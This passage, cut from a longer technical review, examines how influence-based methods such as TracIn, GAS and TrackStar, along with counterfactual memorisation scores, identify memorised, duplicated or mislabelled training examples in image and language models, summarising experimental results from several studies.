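They also tested whether a model could reproduce a record by giving it the question and using BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, to compare its answer with the one in the training data.

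| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, but five times the BLEU. Someone who used self-influence to find the records most at risk of extraction would therefore have tended to pick unique records, which were less at risk.

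Self-influence drops because the other versions make up for the missing one. Each model was trained on a random half of the records, so a model trained without one version was also trained without the other four only one time in 16. If a single near-duplicate could fully replace a record, self-influence would have fallen to about 1.41/16, or 0.09. It fell only to 0.495, so training on more versions must have kept lowering the loss.

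An average BLEU of 0.363 is far from word-for-word copying. In one example with a BLEU of 0.499, the model reproduced most of an answer about the origin of the name "Chilean sea bass" but got the inventor's name and the date wrong.

The last row of the table suggests a remedy, which is to compare the two largest influences on a record. For a unique record, the largest was usually its own, and no other record's influence was nearly as large. For a record with near-duplicates, the second-largest was nearly as large as the first. Meeus and colleagues found that the ratio of the two separated these kinds of record more clearly than self-influence did.

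They then used the ratio to look for natural near-duplicates among 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, again with 1,000 networks. They considered only pictures with above-median self-influence, to avoid dividing one tiny influence by another. The picture with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another picture's influence on it was 0.6681. The two pictures looked almost identical, as did the two pictures in each of the pairs with the next five lowest ratios.

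Only some of these retraining results carry over to TracIn. Near-duplicates have almost the same gradient at every checkpoint, so their TracInCP influence on each other should nearly equal their self-influence, and the ratio should be close to 1 for TracInCP too. The threefold drop in self-influence may not carry over, because TracIn self-influence falls only if training on one version has shrunk the gradients of the others by the time the checkpoints are saved, and only by as much as they have shrunk. In the four-example calculation, the copies kept substantial TracIn scores even though retraining gave them zero.

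*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) shows a related problem with TracIn itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". These networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, whereas networks trained without the zeros did so about half the time. As a group, the zeros therefore had a very large influence on how the networks classified new zeros.

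The pictures of zeros resemble each other so closely that the network learned them quickly. During training, their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of many other pictures, so their gradients were tiny. Neither TracIn nor TracInCP consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential training pictures for a new zero. Small gradients also mean low self-influence, so a group of similar examples can determine a network's predictions even though each example's score makes it look unimportant.

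### Large gradients

The opposite problem is that misclassified examples have large gradients and can appear influential for many unrelated predictions, as in the earlier text classification task. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often this happens with influence functions in *RelatIF*. For each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they listed the five training pictures that helped most. The 50,000 places on these lists were filled by only 4,869 different pictures, and the network gave the correct labels of these pictures an average probability of 0.511.

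High-loss examples can have a real effect on the network. Barshan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, removed the top-ranked training example for each of 100 test digits in turn, and retrained. Removing these examples changed the parameters and the training losses about ten times as much as removing examples chosen by a method that corrects for size. But the high-loss examples affected the model broadly and were a poor explanation of any particular prediction.

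The correction described earlier, dividing each gradient by its length, turns TracInCP into what Hammoudeh and Lowd call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \frac{g_{t_i}(z) \cdot g_{t_i}(z')}{\lVert g_{t_i}(z) \rVert \, \lVert g_{t_i}(z') \rVert}$$

To illustrate the difference, suppose a test picture of a cat has a gradient of length 1, and we want to know which of two training pictures explains the model's prediction for it. There is one checkpoint, with a step size of 1.

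| Training picture | Gradient length | Cosine with the test picture | TracInCP | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified lorry | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Similar cat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

TracInCP ranks the lorry first because its gradient is 20 times as long, while GAS ranks the similar cat first.

After normalisation, the five top-ranked pictures in the experiment with the zeros were consistently all zeros. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested normalisation on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. They removed the training pictures that each method ranked as most influential for a test picture, retrained, and counted how often the new networks misclassified it. On average, the normalised scores led to at least as many misclassifications as the original scores at every percentage removed. This is stronger evidence than visual similarity because it measures an effect on predictions, although it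 tests groups of training pictures rather than single ones.

Barshan and colleagues' correction increased the number of different pictures in their lists from 4,869 to 26,430, with an average probability of 0.928. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that influence functions often returned outliers, whereas cosines between gradients returned visually similar pictures. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) normalises gradients for the same reason.

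Normalisation can't correct self-influence, because dividing each gradient by its length gives every example the same score. One of Barshan and colleagues' corrections divides an example's influence on others by the square root of its self-influence. Dividing self-influence by its own square root leaves that square root, which ranks examples in the same order as before.

Even for cross-influence, normalisation discards information about the size of the gradients. A training picture with a tiny gradient can have a gradient cosine close to 1 with a test picture, although it barely changed the network at that checkpoint. Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that large gradients have large effects. GAS is therefore better for finding related examples, and TracInCP is better for estimating how much each one changed the loss.

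### One score, several causes

The inventors of TracIn describe high self-influence as a sign that an example is mislabelled or rare. Liu and Pruthi's (2021) blog post, *TracIn*, gives the example of an oscilloscope picture that shows only the wave on the screen. Ordinary oscilloscope pictures, with knobs and wires, had low self-influence. *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) also lists ambiguous examples and examples that are difficult for other reasons among the causes. Some difficult examples are never fitted at all, like the blurred picture in the earlier sections.

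Even wrong labels don't reliably get the highest scores. Bejan and colleagues studied Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. When they shuffled the answers of 10% of the records, 94% of the altered records were in the top 30% by self-influence, but only 29% were in the top 20%. They suggest that other kinds of outlier scored higher.

The results for natural mistakes were very different. Experts had checked 205 randomly chosen records, and none of the mislabelled ones were in the top 20%. Most had low or middling scores. The sample is small, and the surrounding experiments used influence functions instead of TracIn, but the result is a reason to be cautious about tests that rely on artificial errors.

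A mislabelled example may have low self-influence because annotators repeat their mistakes. If they often label hairless cats as dogs, training on each wrong label helps the network fit the others, which doesn't happen with randomly shuffled labels. The network can then learn the mistake as a pattern, and its gradients on these pictures shrink early, as they do for correctly labelled tabbies.

Removing high-scoring examples can help or hurt, because the causes of high scores differ. The table gives Bejan and colleagues' results for question answering after they removed the 10% of training examples with the highest self-influence. TriviaQA is a cleaner dataset of trivia questions, and F1 measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

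| Training data | Test data | F1 with all records | F1 after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 63.97 | 63.06 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 80.17 | 76.96 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 20.55 | 21.85 |

In the first two rows, removing the high-scoring records did not improve F1. This doesn't prove that those records were especially useful, since losing any 10% of the data might lower F1 somewhat. In the last row, the same removal from Natural Questions helped when the test questions came from elsewhere. Bejan and colleagues suggest that the removed records had taught the model patterns of noise that also occur in the Natural Questions test set.

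To avoid a fixed cut-off, they divide the training data into equal groups by self-influence, and an algorithm learns during training which groups to draw from. On a dataset of toxic comments, this raised F1 from 67.37 to 70.56, while removing the 5% of comments with the highest self-influence lowered it to 67.22. The algorithm used the highest-scoring group heavily throughout training, so those comments were probably not just noise.

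A single example's final prediction and cross-influences can help distinguish the causes. The table shows what we would expect from how TracIn works, but real cases will be less clear-cut.

| Cause of a high score | Does the network fit the example? | Expected cross-influences |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but correct | Yes | Positive with a few similar examples, if there are any |
| Wrong label | Usually, in a large network | Negative with examples of the true class |
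| Ambiguous | Often | Positive with one class and negative with another that looks similar |
| Never fitted | No | Large with many unrelated examples |
| Near-duplicates learned late | Yes | About as large as the self-influence |

### Checkpoints, layers and random seeds

Pruthi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that self-influence picks out different mislabelled pictures at different checkpoints, so a mislabelled frog might score high at only some of them. Using more checkpoints helps. In their earlier work on scaling up influence functions, Schioppa and colleagues randomly relabelled 20% of a sample of MNIST digits and used self-influence to find the relabelled digits. They measured the rankings by average precision, which is 100 if every relabelled digit ranks above every unaltered one. TracIn scored 94.0 with only the last checkpoint and 98.7 with ten.

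The choice of layers also matters, but not always in the same direction. Schioppa and colleagues used a translation model to look for 256 mismatched sentence pairs among 4,096. With influence functions, average precision fell from 54.4 with all layers to 28.5 with only the last three layers of the decoder, the part of the model that produces the translation. With compressed gradients from the final checkpoint, which is close to TracIn with one checkpoint, it fell from 31.3 to 23.5. But for an image model they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the upper layers alone did slightly better than the whole network.

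When a score uses every layer, the layers don't necessarily contribute equally. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's image networks, the first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length for the test pictures they examined. A whole-network score can therefore depend mostly on two small layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest normalising each layer separately for cross-influence. Doing so for self-influence would again give every example the same score, but someone could instead compute a score for each layer and check whether the scores agree.

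Bejan and colleagues provide the best evidence on random seeds. They trained each model twice, changing the batch size, data order and starting parameters together, and compared the two TracIn self-influence rankings. ParaCrawl is the noisy web collection of German-English sentence pairs from the earlier translation experiment.

| Model and data | Layers | Shared examples in the top 10% | Rank correlation |
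|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5 on Natural Questions | First | 80% | 0.94 |
| LongT5 on Natural Questions | Last | 87% | 0.95 |
| Transformer on ParaCrawl | First | 63% | 0.87 |
| Transformer on ParaCrawl | Last | 65% | 0.90 |

Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of the examples in their top 10%, so these scores are fairly stable. They are much more stable than the cross-influences in an earlier study by K and Søgaard, which had rank correlations below 0.07. But on ParaCrawl, about a third of the examples in one run's top 10% weren't in the other's. That may not matter for cleaning a large dataset, but it does matter when interpreting one example's score.

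LongT5 was already a trained language model before the experiment, which may partly explain why its rankings agreed so well. Stable rankings can still be inaccurate, since the blurred picture will probably get a high score with every seed if the network can't fit it.

Self-influence rankings differed more between models than between runs of the same model. Using influence functions and the last layers, Bejan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between two runs of the same LongT5 model. The correlation was 0.43 between versions with 220 million and 770 million parameters, and 0.29 between two versions with different attention mechanisms. Scores from the first layers were less sensitive to the change of model, with correlations of 0.78, 0.63 and 0.59 for the same three comparisons.

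Some of that disagreement may be real. Lukasik and colleagues found that larger networks memorise some examples more and others less, so even a perfect measure of memorisation would rank examples differently for different models. Self-influence scores from a small model therefore shouldn't be used in place of scores from a larger one.

### High scores in crowded places

Self-influence scores can be hard to interpret. In the original TracIn work, Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to predict house prices in California and mapped the training examples with the highest and lowest self-influence. The highest scores came from densely populated areas and the lowest from sparsely populated ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if high self-influence indicated rarity, since houses in remote areas have few others near them.

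Pruthi and colleagues explain this by arguing that it is reasonable for the network to memorise in a dense area, but that memorising in a sparse one would hurt performance, so the network learns from houses elsewhere. Feldman's theory gives this some support. In that theory, memorising an example helps if more of its kind are likely to turn up, and more houses will turn up in a city than in a desert. But Feldman's argument is about examples that the rest of the data can't predict, and a house in a city has many neighbours that could help to predict its price.

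The network's accuracy suggests another explanation. The network explained 72% of the variance in prices on the training set and 70% on the test set. The gap is small, so it can't have memorised much on average, though it could still have memorised a few houses. It also fitted its training data poorly. With 28% of the variance unexplained, its typical error on a training house was about half the standard deviation of prices ($\sqrt{0.28} \approx 0.53$).

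For a squared-error loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$, where $f$ is the predicted price and $y$ the actual one, the gradient is the error times the gradient of the prediction. Self-influence is therefore

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, (f_{t_i} - y)^2 \, \lVert \nabla f_{t_i} \rVert^2$$

If the prediction gradients are similar, a house whose predicted price is off by $200,000 at every checkpoint has 16 times the self-influence of one whose predicted price is off by $50,000. Prices in a dense city can vary a lot between nearby streets, for reasons that may not be in the data. High scores could therefore belong to houses that the network never learned to price.

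We can't tell from a map which explanation is right, so the example doesn't establish that the network memorised the city houses. Mapping the training errors too would help. If the high-scoring houses still had large errors at the end of training, the network hadn't memorised their prices. If their errors were small, the next test would be to retrain without some of them and see whether the errors on those houses grew. Pruthi and colleagues present the example to illustrate a use of TracIn, not to evaluate the method.

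### How to read one high score

Suppose the hairless cat has a TracIn self-influence of 2.13, as in the earlier table, which puts it in the top 1% of the training set. We want to know whether the network memorised it. The numbers below are invented.

At the end of training, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, so it has fitted the picture. Checking the fit would have ruled out the blurred picture, whose self-influence was even higher.

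The strongest cross-influences can help distinguish a rare picture with a correct label from one that is duplicated or mislabelled. The first step is to rank the other training pictures by GAS to find any near-duplicates, since misclassified pictures could crowd them out of the TracInCP ranking. The hairless cat's closest match has an average cosine of 0.3, and the two pictures don't look alike. A cosine of 0.98 would have suggested a second copy. The next step is to check the label using the largest TracInCP scores. If most of the strongest opponents were ordinary cats, the label would probably be wrong, but the strongest opponent is a hairless dog, as we would expect for a rare picture with a correct label.

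In five more training runs with different seeds, the picture's self-influence ranges from 1.5 to 2.6 and is always in the top 5%. All five networks also fit the picture. If the score had been high in only one run, the order of the examples or the starting parameters might have caused it.

**Retrain without the example.** None of the earlier steps shows what the network would predict if it had never trained on the picture. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, explain why TracIn can't predict this reliably. Let $\delta_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as we give example $z$ more weight in training. For plain gradient descent, their result amounts to

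$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t \, g_t(z) - \eta_t H_t \delta_t$$

where $g_t(z)$ counts only at steps that use $z$, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at step $t$. TracIn includes the middle term, which is the direct effect of training on $z$, but omits the last term, which is the effect on later steps that SGD-influence tracks. In experiments with language and image models, the predictions of influence methods became less accurate as training continued, even without any randomness.

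So we train 25 networks with the hairless cat and 25 without it, counting the six runs we already have. Of those trained with it, 24 predict "cat", compared with 3 of those trained without it. The estimated memorisation score is $0.96 - 0.12 = 0.84$, with a standard error of about 0.08, so the network did memorise the picture.

Each training run of Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 takes four hours, so at that rate the 50 runs take 200 hours for one picture. If there are 100 suspicious pictures, each run can leave out a random half of them, so the same 50 runs give a rough score for each picture. Including or omitting near-duplicates together in each run keeps them from lowering each other's scores.

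## What do these measures show in language models?

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The tokens themselves serve as the labels, so researchers can apply the memorisation score to text with little change. In small models, as with images, a training text usually needs to be memorised to have much effect on a new text, but many memorised texts have no such effect. Nobody can retrain a large language model hundreds of times, so studies of larger models rely on gradients or on checkpoints from a single run. The most detailed gradient study found that memorised texts differ from other texts mainly in the direction rather than the size of the updates they produce.

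### Scoring documents

Zhang and colleagues keep Feldman's comparison between models trained with and without an example, but measure accuracy per token. The model sees the true text up to each position and predicts the next token. If $M(h, x)$ is the share of tokens in document $x$ that model $h$ predicts correctly, and $S$ is the random subset of documents it trained on, then

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[M(h, x) \mid x \in S\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[M(h, x) \mid x \notin S\right]$$

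For a recipe of 100 tokens, a counterfactual memorisation score of 0.3 means that training on the recipe lets the model predict 30 more of its tokens.

They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three datasets: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and English Wikipedia. For each dataset they trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 hadn't.

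The models made 60 passes through their data, although they began to overfit after about five. Their scores are probably higher than ordinary training would produce, because scores rose with the number of passes and large language models usually make only one or two. On RealNews, the models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in training documents and 31.1% in validation documents, which they hadn't trained on. By Feldman's result about averages, the mean score should be about the difference between these two accuracies, or 0.165.

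These RealNews documents show the range:

| Document | Memorisation score |
|---|---|
| News bulletin in capital letters | 0.65 |
| Soup recipe, with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| Report about a suspended student | 0.28 |
| Article about stock options, written from a template | 0.04 |

Text with unusual formatting or in several languages generally had the highest scores, followed by reports of specific events. Templated articles scored low because a model can learn the template from other copies.

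About 38,000 RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the score correlated at −0.39 with the number of near-duplicates. A single near-duplicate lowers a score only a little in this experiment, because a model that was not trained on a document has a 75% chance of not having been trained on its near-duplicate either. With ten near-duplicates, the chance that the model was trained on none of them is only 6%. Repetition has the opposite effect on extraction. In the GPT-Neo experiment by Meeus and colleagues, records with near-duplicates were easier to reproduce.

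Extraction tests also need to allow for guessing. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares OLMo-3-32B, an open model, with a reference model that stands in for one not trained on the code. OLMo reproduced 1.6% of the Python functions in one collection almost word for word, but the reference model reproduced 1.2%. After allowing for guessing, the study counts only 0.5% as memorised.

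### Which memorised texts affect new ones?

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each training document influenced every validation document, and plotted each one's largest influence against the training document's memorisation score. Documents with low scores had little influence on any validation document, and large influences generally came from documents with high scores. But the largest influence dropped sharply for documents scoring above about 0.4.

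The reasons are probably similar to those for images. Many of the top-scoring documents are low-quality text, comparable to the cat labelled "chair", and others may contain useful information that does not appear in the much smaller validation set.

The next table compares pairs of a training document and a validation document:

| How the two documents are related | Memorisation score of the training document | Influence on the validation document |
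|---|---|---|
| Same article, saved from two versions of its web address | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Nearly identical article on two sites | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| Two reports of one ice hockey game, with much shared wording | 0.144 | 0.067 |
| Two reports of one turkey recall, one far more detailed | 0.209 | 0.036 |

In the first pair, the two numbers are equal because the texts are the same, so a model that memorised one has memorised the other. In the last pair, the training article lists product codes and dates that the validation article lacks. The model probably memorised many of those details, which don't help it predict the validation article.

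The strongest pairs are therefore copies, as they were in CIFAR-100, and even the hockey reports share whole passages. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would show strong influence between texts that share meaning but not wording, but their models were too small to test this.

### Using one or two models

Estimating the score takes far fewer models if some noise is acceptable. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models can give an unbiased estimate when each text has an even chance of being in the training data of either one. The estimate is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the text. For any one text, though, it also includes the effects of the random split and of chance in training.

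Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use checkpoints from a single run instead. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics. It compares how much the model improves on a group of texts after training on them with how much it improves on validation texts over the same period:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

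$\bar{Y}_c(g)$ is the average log-probability at checkpoint $c$ of the texts that the model trained on at step $g$, and $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ is the same average for the validation texts. Suppose that just before the model trains on a batch, the average is −5,000 for the batch and −5,050 for the validation texts. At a later checkpoint, the averages are −4,880 and −4,950. The average rose by 120 for the batch and by 100 for the validation texts, so the estimated memorisation is the difference, 20.

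This method works if the model would have improved equally on both groups without training on the batch, and if the batch has no effect before the model trains on it. The two groups don't need to be equally difficult. But individual texts can improve at very different rates for reasons unrelated to memorisation, so the method estimates averages for groups and can't score a single text.

Lesci and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints and training data. They used eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and followed 14,300 training texts and 2,000 validation texts through 96 checkpoints of the first pass through the training data. The available checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they treated the texts from each interval as one group.

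Memorisation right after training on a group tended to follow the learning rate and was stronger early in the run than late. Much of it faded by the end of the pass, when many groups had no statistically detectable memorisation left and the groups trained on last had the most. Larger models memorised more and forgot less, while the smallest retained no measurable memorisation. The patterns were similar enough across sizes that those of the 410-million-parameter model could be used to predict those of the 12-billion-parameter model.

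TracIn doesn't subtract this kind of forgetting, so a text from early in training could have high self-influence even if the finished model has lost nearly all trace of it.

The forgetting also fits other evidence about single texts. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, cites attacks designed to identify which texts Pythia models had trained on. The attacks did barely better than random guessing. The paper concludes that word-for-word memorisation usually requires substantial repetition.

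### Last-layer scores and word embeddings

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) found in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that TracIn scores for text classifiers can be nearly useless for choosing which examples to remove if they are computed from only the last layer. They attribute this to cancellation. When nearly every example uses a parameter, some examples push it up and others push it down, so it hardly moves. Its gradients are still large, so it adds a lot to the influence scores.

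Biases, the numbers that a layer adds to its output whatever the input is, are the clearest case of parameters that make TracIn scores worse. In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases. Their gradients added up to more than those of all the other parameters combined, but the biases changed much less during training. Leaving them out of TracIn improved the scores.

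Yeh and colleagues measure cancellation by dividing the total size of the examples' gradients by the total distance the parameters moved:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c \lVert \nabla_W \ell(w_c, z_i) \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}$$

$W$ is the group of parameters, $c$ indexes checkpoints and $i$ indexes training examples. The scores were tested by removing the strongest proponents or opponents of a test article, retraining the model, and recording how the output for the correct topic changed. Removing proponents should lower that output, and removing opponents should raise it.

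| Layer used for TracIn | Cancellation ratio | Change without proponents | Change without opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

With last-layer scores, removing the supposed opponents made the prediction worse. The first layer did about as well as all layers combined.

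Cancellation also affects self-influence, but it is harder to notice there. Self-influence is a sum of squares, so its terms can't cancel. If two examples repeatedly undo each other's changes to a bias, both gain self-influence at every checkpoint, even though the bias ends where it began.

In a language model, the first layer holds the word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word. Only the words in a text have non-zero embedding gradients, so the dot product of two texts' gradients includes only the words they share. Yeh and colleagues call this version TracIn-WE. At one checkpoint, leaving out the step size, it is

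$$\mathrm{TracInWE}(x, x') = \sum_{w \in x \cap x'} \nabla_{\Theta_w} \ell(x) \cdot \nabla_{\Theta_w} \ell(x')$$

where $\Theta_w$ is the embedding of word $w$. It isn't a simple count of shared words, because each gradient passes through all the later layers and so depends on context. For example, two sentence pairs that used "not" as a plain negation had a gradient product of 0.34 for that word. When one of them was compared with a pair containing "not only", the product was −0.05.

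TracIn-WE was tested on BERT, an older language model, trained to recognise toxic comments. Removing the proponents it chose lowered the output for the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for last-layer TracIn. Removing examples chosen by a simple measure of word overlap, combined with how badly the model predicted each example, lowered it by 0.067. Much, but not all, of TracIn-WE's advantage over last-layer TracIn therefore comes from matching words.

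When the training comments shared almost no words with the test comment, the effect of TracIn-WE fell to 0.018. The remaining effect came from the special tokens that mark the start and end of every text. Yeh and colleagues warn that the last-layer problem may not occur in models that generate text.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) uses embedding gradients with larger language models, but replaces the dot product with cosine similarity. It examines whether a model's stated confidence depends more on training texts about the question's subject or on texts that merely express confidence.

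### Influential texts that don't state the fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, introduced TrackStar, a descendant of TracIn for much larger models. The paper applies it to a model with 8 billion parameters and to all of that model's training data, which was 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. TrackStar uses only the final checkpoint and processes each gradient in four steps:

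1. Divide each entry by its typical size, $\sqrt{V}$, which the optimiser has already estimated.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, $P$.
3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ records which directions are common among the gradients. This gives less weight to directions that all the test questions share, such as those produced by their wording.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

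The influence score is the dot product of two processed gradients:

$$\mathrm{score}(z, z') = \frac{G(z) \cdot G(z')}{\lVert G(z) \rVert \, \lVert G(z') \rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2} P \, \frac{\nabla \ell(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The processed gradients take up 87 terabytes.

The team tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages and used another language model to judge whether any of them stated the fact. They also measured how much one more training step on a passage raised the probability of the correct answer. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and with Gecko, which compares the meanings of texts.

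| Method | Facts stated in at least one of the ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The dot product, the method closest to TracIn, often retrieved long, irrelevant passages because their gradients were large. Normalisation made the biggest difference, as it did in the image experiments.

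The passages that most raised the probability of an answer often did not state the fact. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar selected. Some influential passages made the answer more likely in general, and others contained a related name. For example, the top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was about a different man called Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the first name.

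However, the test measures the effect of one extra training step on a finished model. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, that passage may now have a smaller gradient and less effect in this test. The team suggests this is one reason TrackStar retrieved fewer passages that stated the fact when the fact was very common. The results therefore show which passages would change the finished model, but not what the model would know if it had never trained on them.

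Gradient similarity can also reflect the form of a text more than its content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* rewrites questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false and multiple choice. Across eight models, gradients from different benchmarks in similar formats had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise. Gradients from the same benchmark in two very different formats had a cosine similarity of about zero.

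This also affected real data selection. When LESS chose training examples for a multiple-choice test, it picked examples with single-letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. These were fine-tuning examples, so the result may not apply to ordinary web pages. But it means that high cross-influence between two questions doesn't show that they require the same knowledge.

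### Sensitivity, update size and alignment

Eichin and colleagues used gradients to study memorisation directly. They split each training text's effect on another text into three factors. For training text $z$ and predicted text $x$ at step $s$,

$$\text{fall in loss on } x = \lVert \Phi_s(x) \rVert \; \lVert u_s^z \rVert \; \cos\left(\Phi_s(x), u_s^z\right)$$

- **Sensitivity**, $\lVert \Phi_s(x) \rVert$, is how strongly the loss on $x$ reacts to changes in the parameters. $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of that loss, averaged along the line from the old parameters to the new ones.
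- **Update size**, $\lVert u_s^z \rVert$, is how far $z$ moves the parameters after AdamW has rescaled its gradient.
- **Alignment** is the cosine of the angle between the two, with the sign chosen so that a positive value means $z$ lowers the loss on $x$.

Averaging the gradient over the step removes TracIn's straight-line error. On the first visit to copy A in the earlier four-example model, the gradient's size falls steadily from 1 to 0.5, so its average is 0.75. Multiplying this by the distance moved, 0.5, gives 0.375, which is exactly the fall in loss, whereas TracIn gave 0.5.

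A text's alignment with its own update would be 1 for very small steps of plain gradient descent, but AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which changes the direction. For example, if a gradient is (3, 4) and AdamW divides the entries by 1 and 4, the update points along (3, 1), and the cosine between the gradient and the update is 0.82.

Eichin and colleagues studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 128 sequences of 64 tokens, in four groups of 32. They counted a sequence as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They left out code and sequences with repeating patterns, which a model can continue without memorising them. The table gives the results for the model with 1 billion parameters.

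| Group | Occurrences in the training data | Alignment with own update | Alignment with other data's updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, frequent ("recited") | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative |
| Memorised, rare ("recollected") | Up to 5 | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorised, frequent | More than 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Not memorised, rare | Up to 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |

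Memorised sequences were therefore better aligned with their own updates than the controls were. The difference appeared early, and the groups' average losses also began to separate within the first 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences. Its performance on a test of basic grammar levelled off around the same time, so it didn't learn general rules first and memorise the exceptions later.

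The frequent memorised sequences had the smallest updates of the four groups. A measure based only on update size would therefore rank them below sequences that the model never memorised. The AdamW version of self-influence would do the same if its value comes mainly from the size of the rescaled gradient.

It is less clear what plain TracIn would do, because Eichin and colleagues don't report TracIn scores. Its self-influence sums squared gradient norms before rescaling, so it is closer to the square of sensitivity, which was highest for the frequent memorised sequences. Their results show that two reasonable definitions of "gradient size" can rank the same texts in opposite ways, so a study that uses one needs to specify whether it rescales the gradients.

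### Why frequent texts need repetition

The last column of the table suggests why repetition matters. From about step 256, updates from other training data and weight decay both tended to raise the loss on the frequent memorised sequences. The model kept losing what it had learned about these sequences and needed more copies to relearn it. Other updates had almost no net effect on the rare memorised sequences, so a few occurrences were enough for the model to memorise them.

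Part of this contrast probably comes from how the groups were chosen. If other data had overwritten a rare sequence, the finished model couldn't reproduce it, so it wouldn't be in the memorised group. The result therefore explains how the rare sequences in that group stayed memorised, but it doesn't show that rare sequences in general are unlikely to be forgotten.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) observed the forgetting more directly. It trained a model on short stories and repeated one sequence every 40 steps. The loss on that sequence fell after each repetition and rose again before the next, and these swings stayed large late in training. The swings were smaller when the model had some neurons reserved for that sequence, because training on other texts couldn't overwrite those neurons.

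In the Pythia study, the overwriting was weaker in larger models. This agrees with Lesci and colleagues, who found by a completely different method that larger models forget less.

In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) changed the gradients to make models memorise more. They mixed the ordinary loss with a sharpened version that exaggerates the difference between likely and unlikely tokens, and used a setting $\alpha$ to control the mixture. In six models, raising $\alpha$ improved accuracy on test questions they had added to the training data, while accuracy on other questions stayed about the same.

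They argue that the sharpened loss strengthens predictions that are already confident, so frequent texts gain most. Their formula implies the opposite. With only two possible tokens and the sharpening used in the main experiments, the correct token's gradient shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.17 if its probability is 0.6, but grows from 0.6 to about 9.8 if its probability is 0.4. Their measurements agree. The gap in loss between rare and frequent sequences was about 4.4 with the ordinary loss and 2.5 at $\alpha = 0.8$, so the rare sequences gained more, although they were still harder to recall.

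### Predicting and removing memorised text

Eichin and colleagues tested whether their measurements could predict which sequences the finished model would reproduce. Using features from a single checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier on the 128 sequences, half of them memorised, and tested it on sequences it hadn't trained on.

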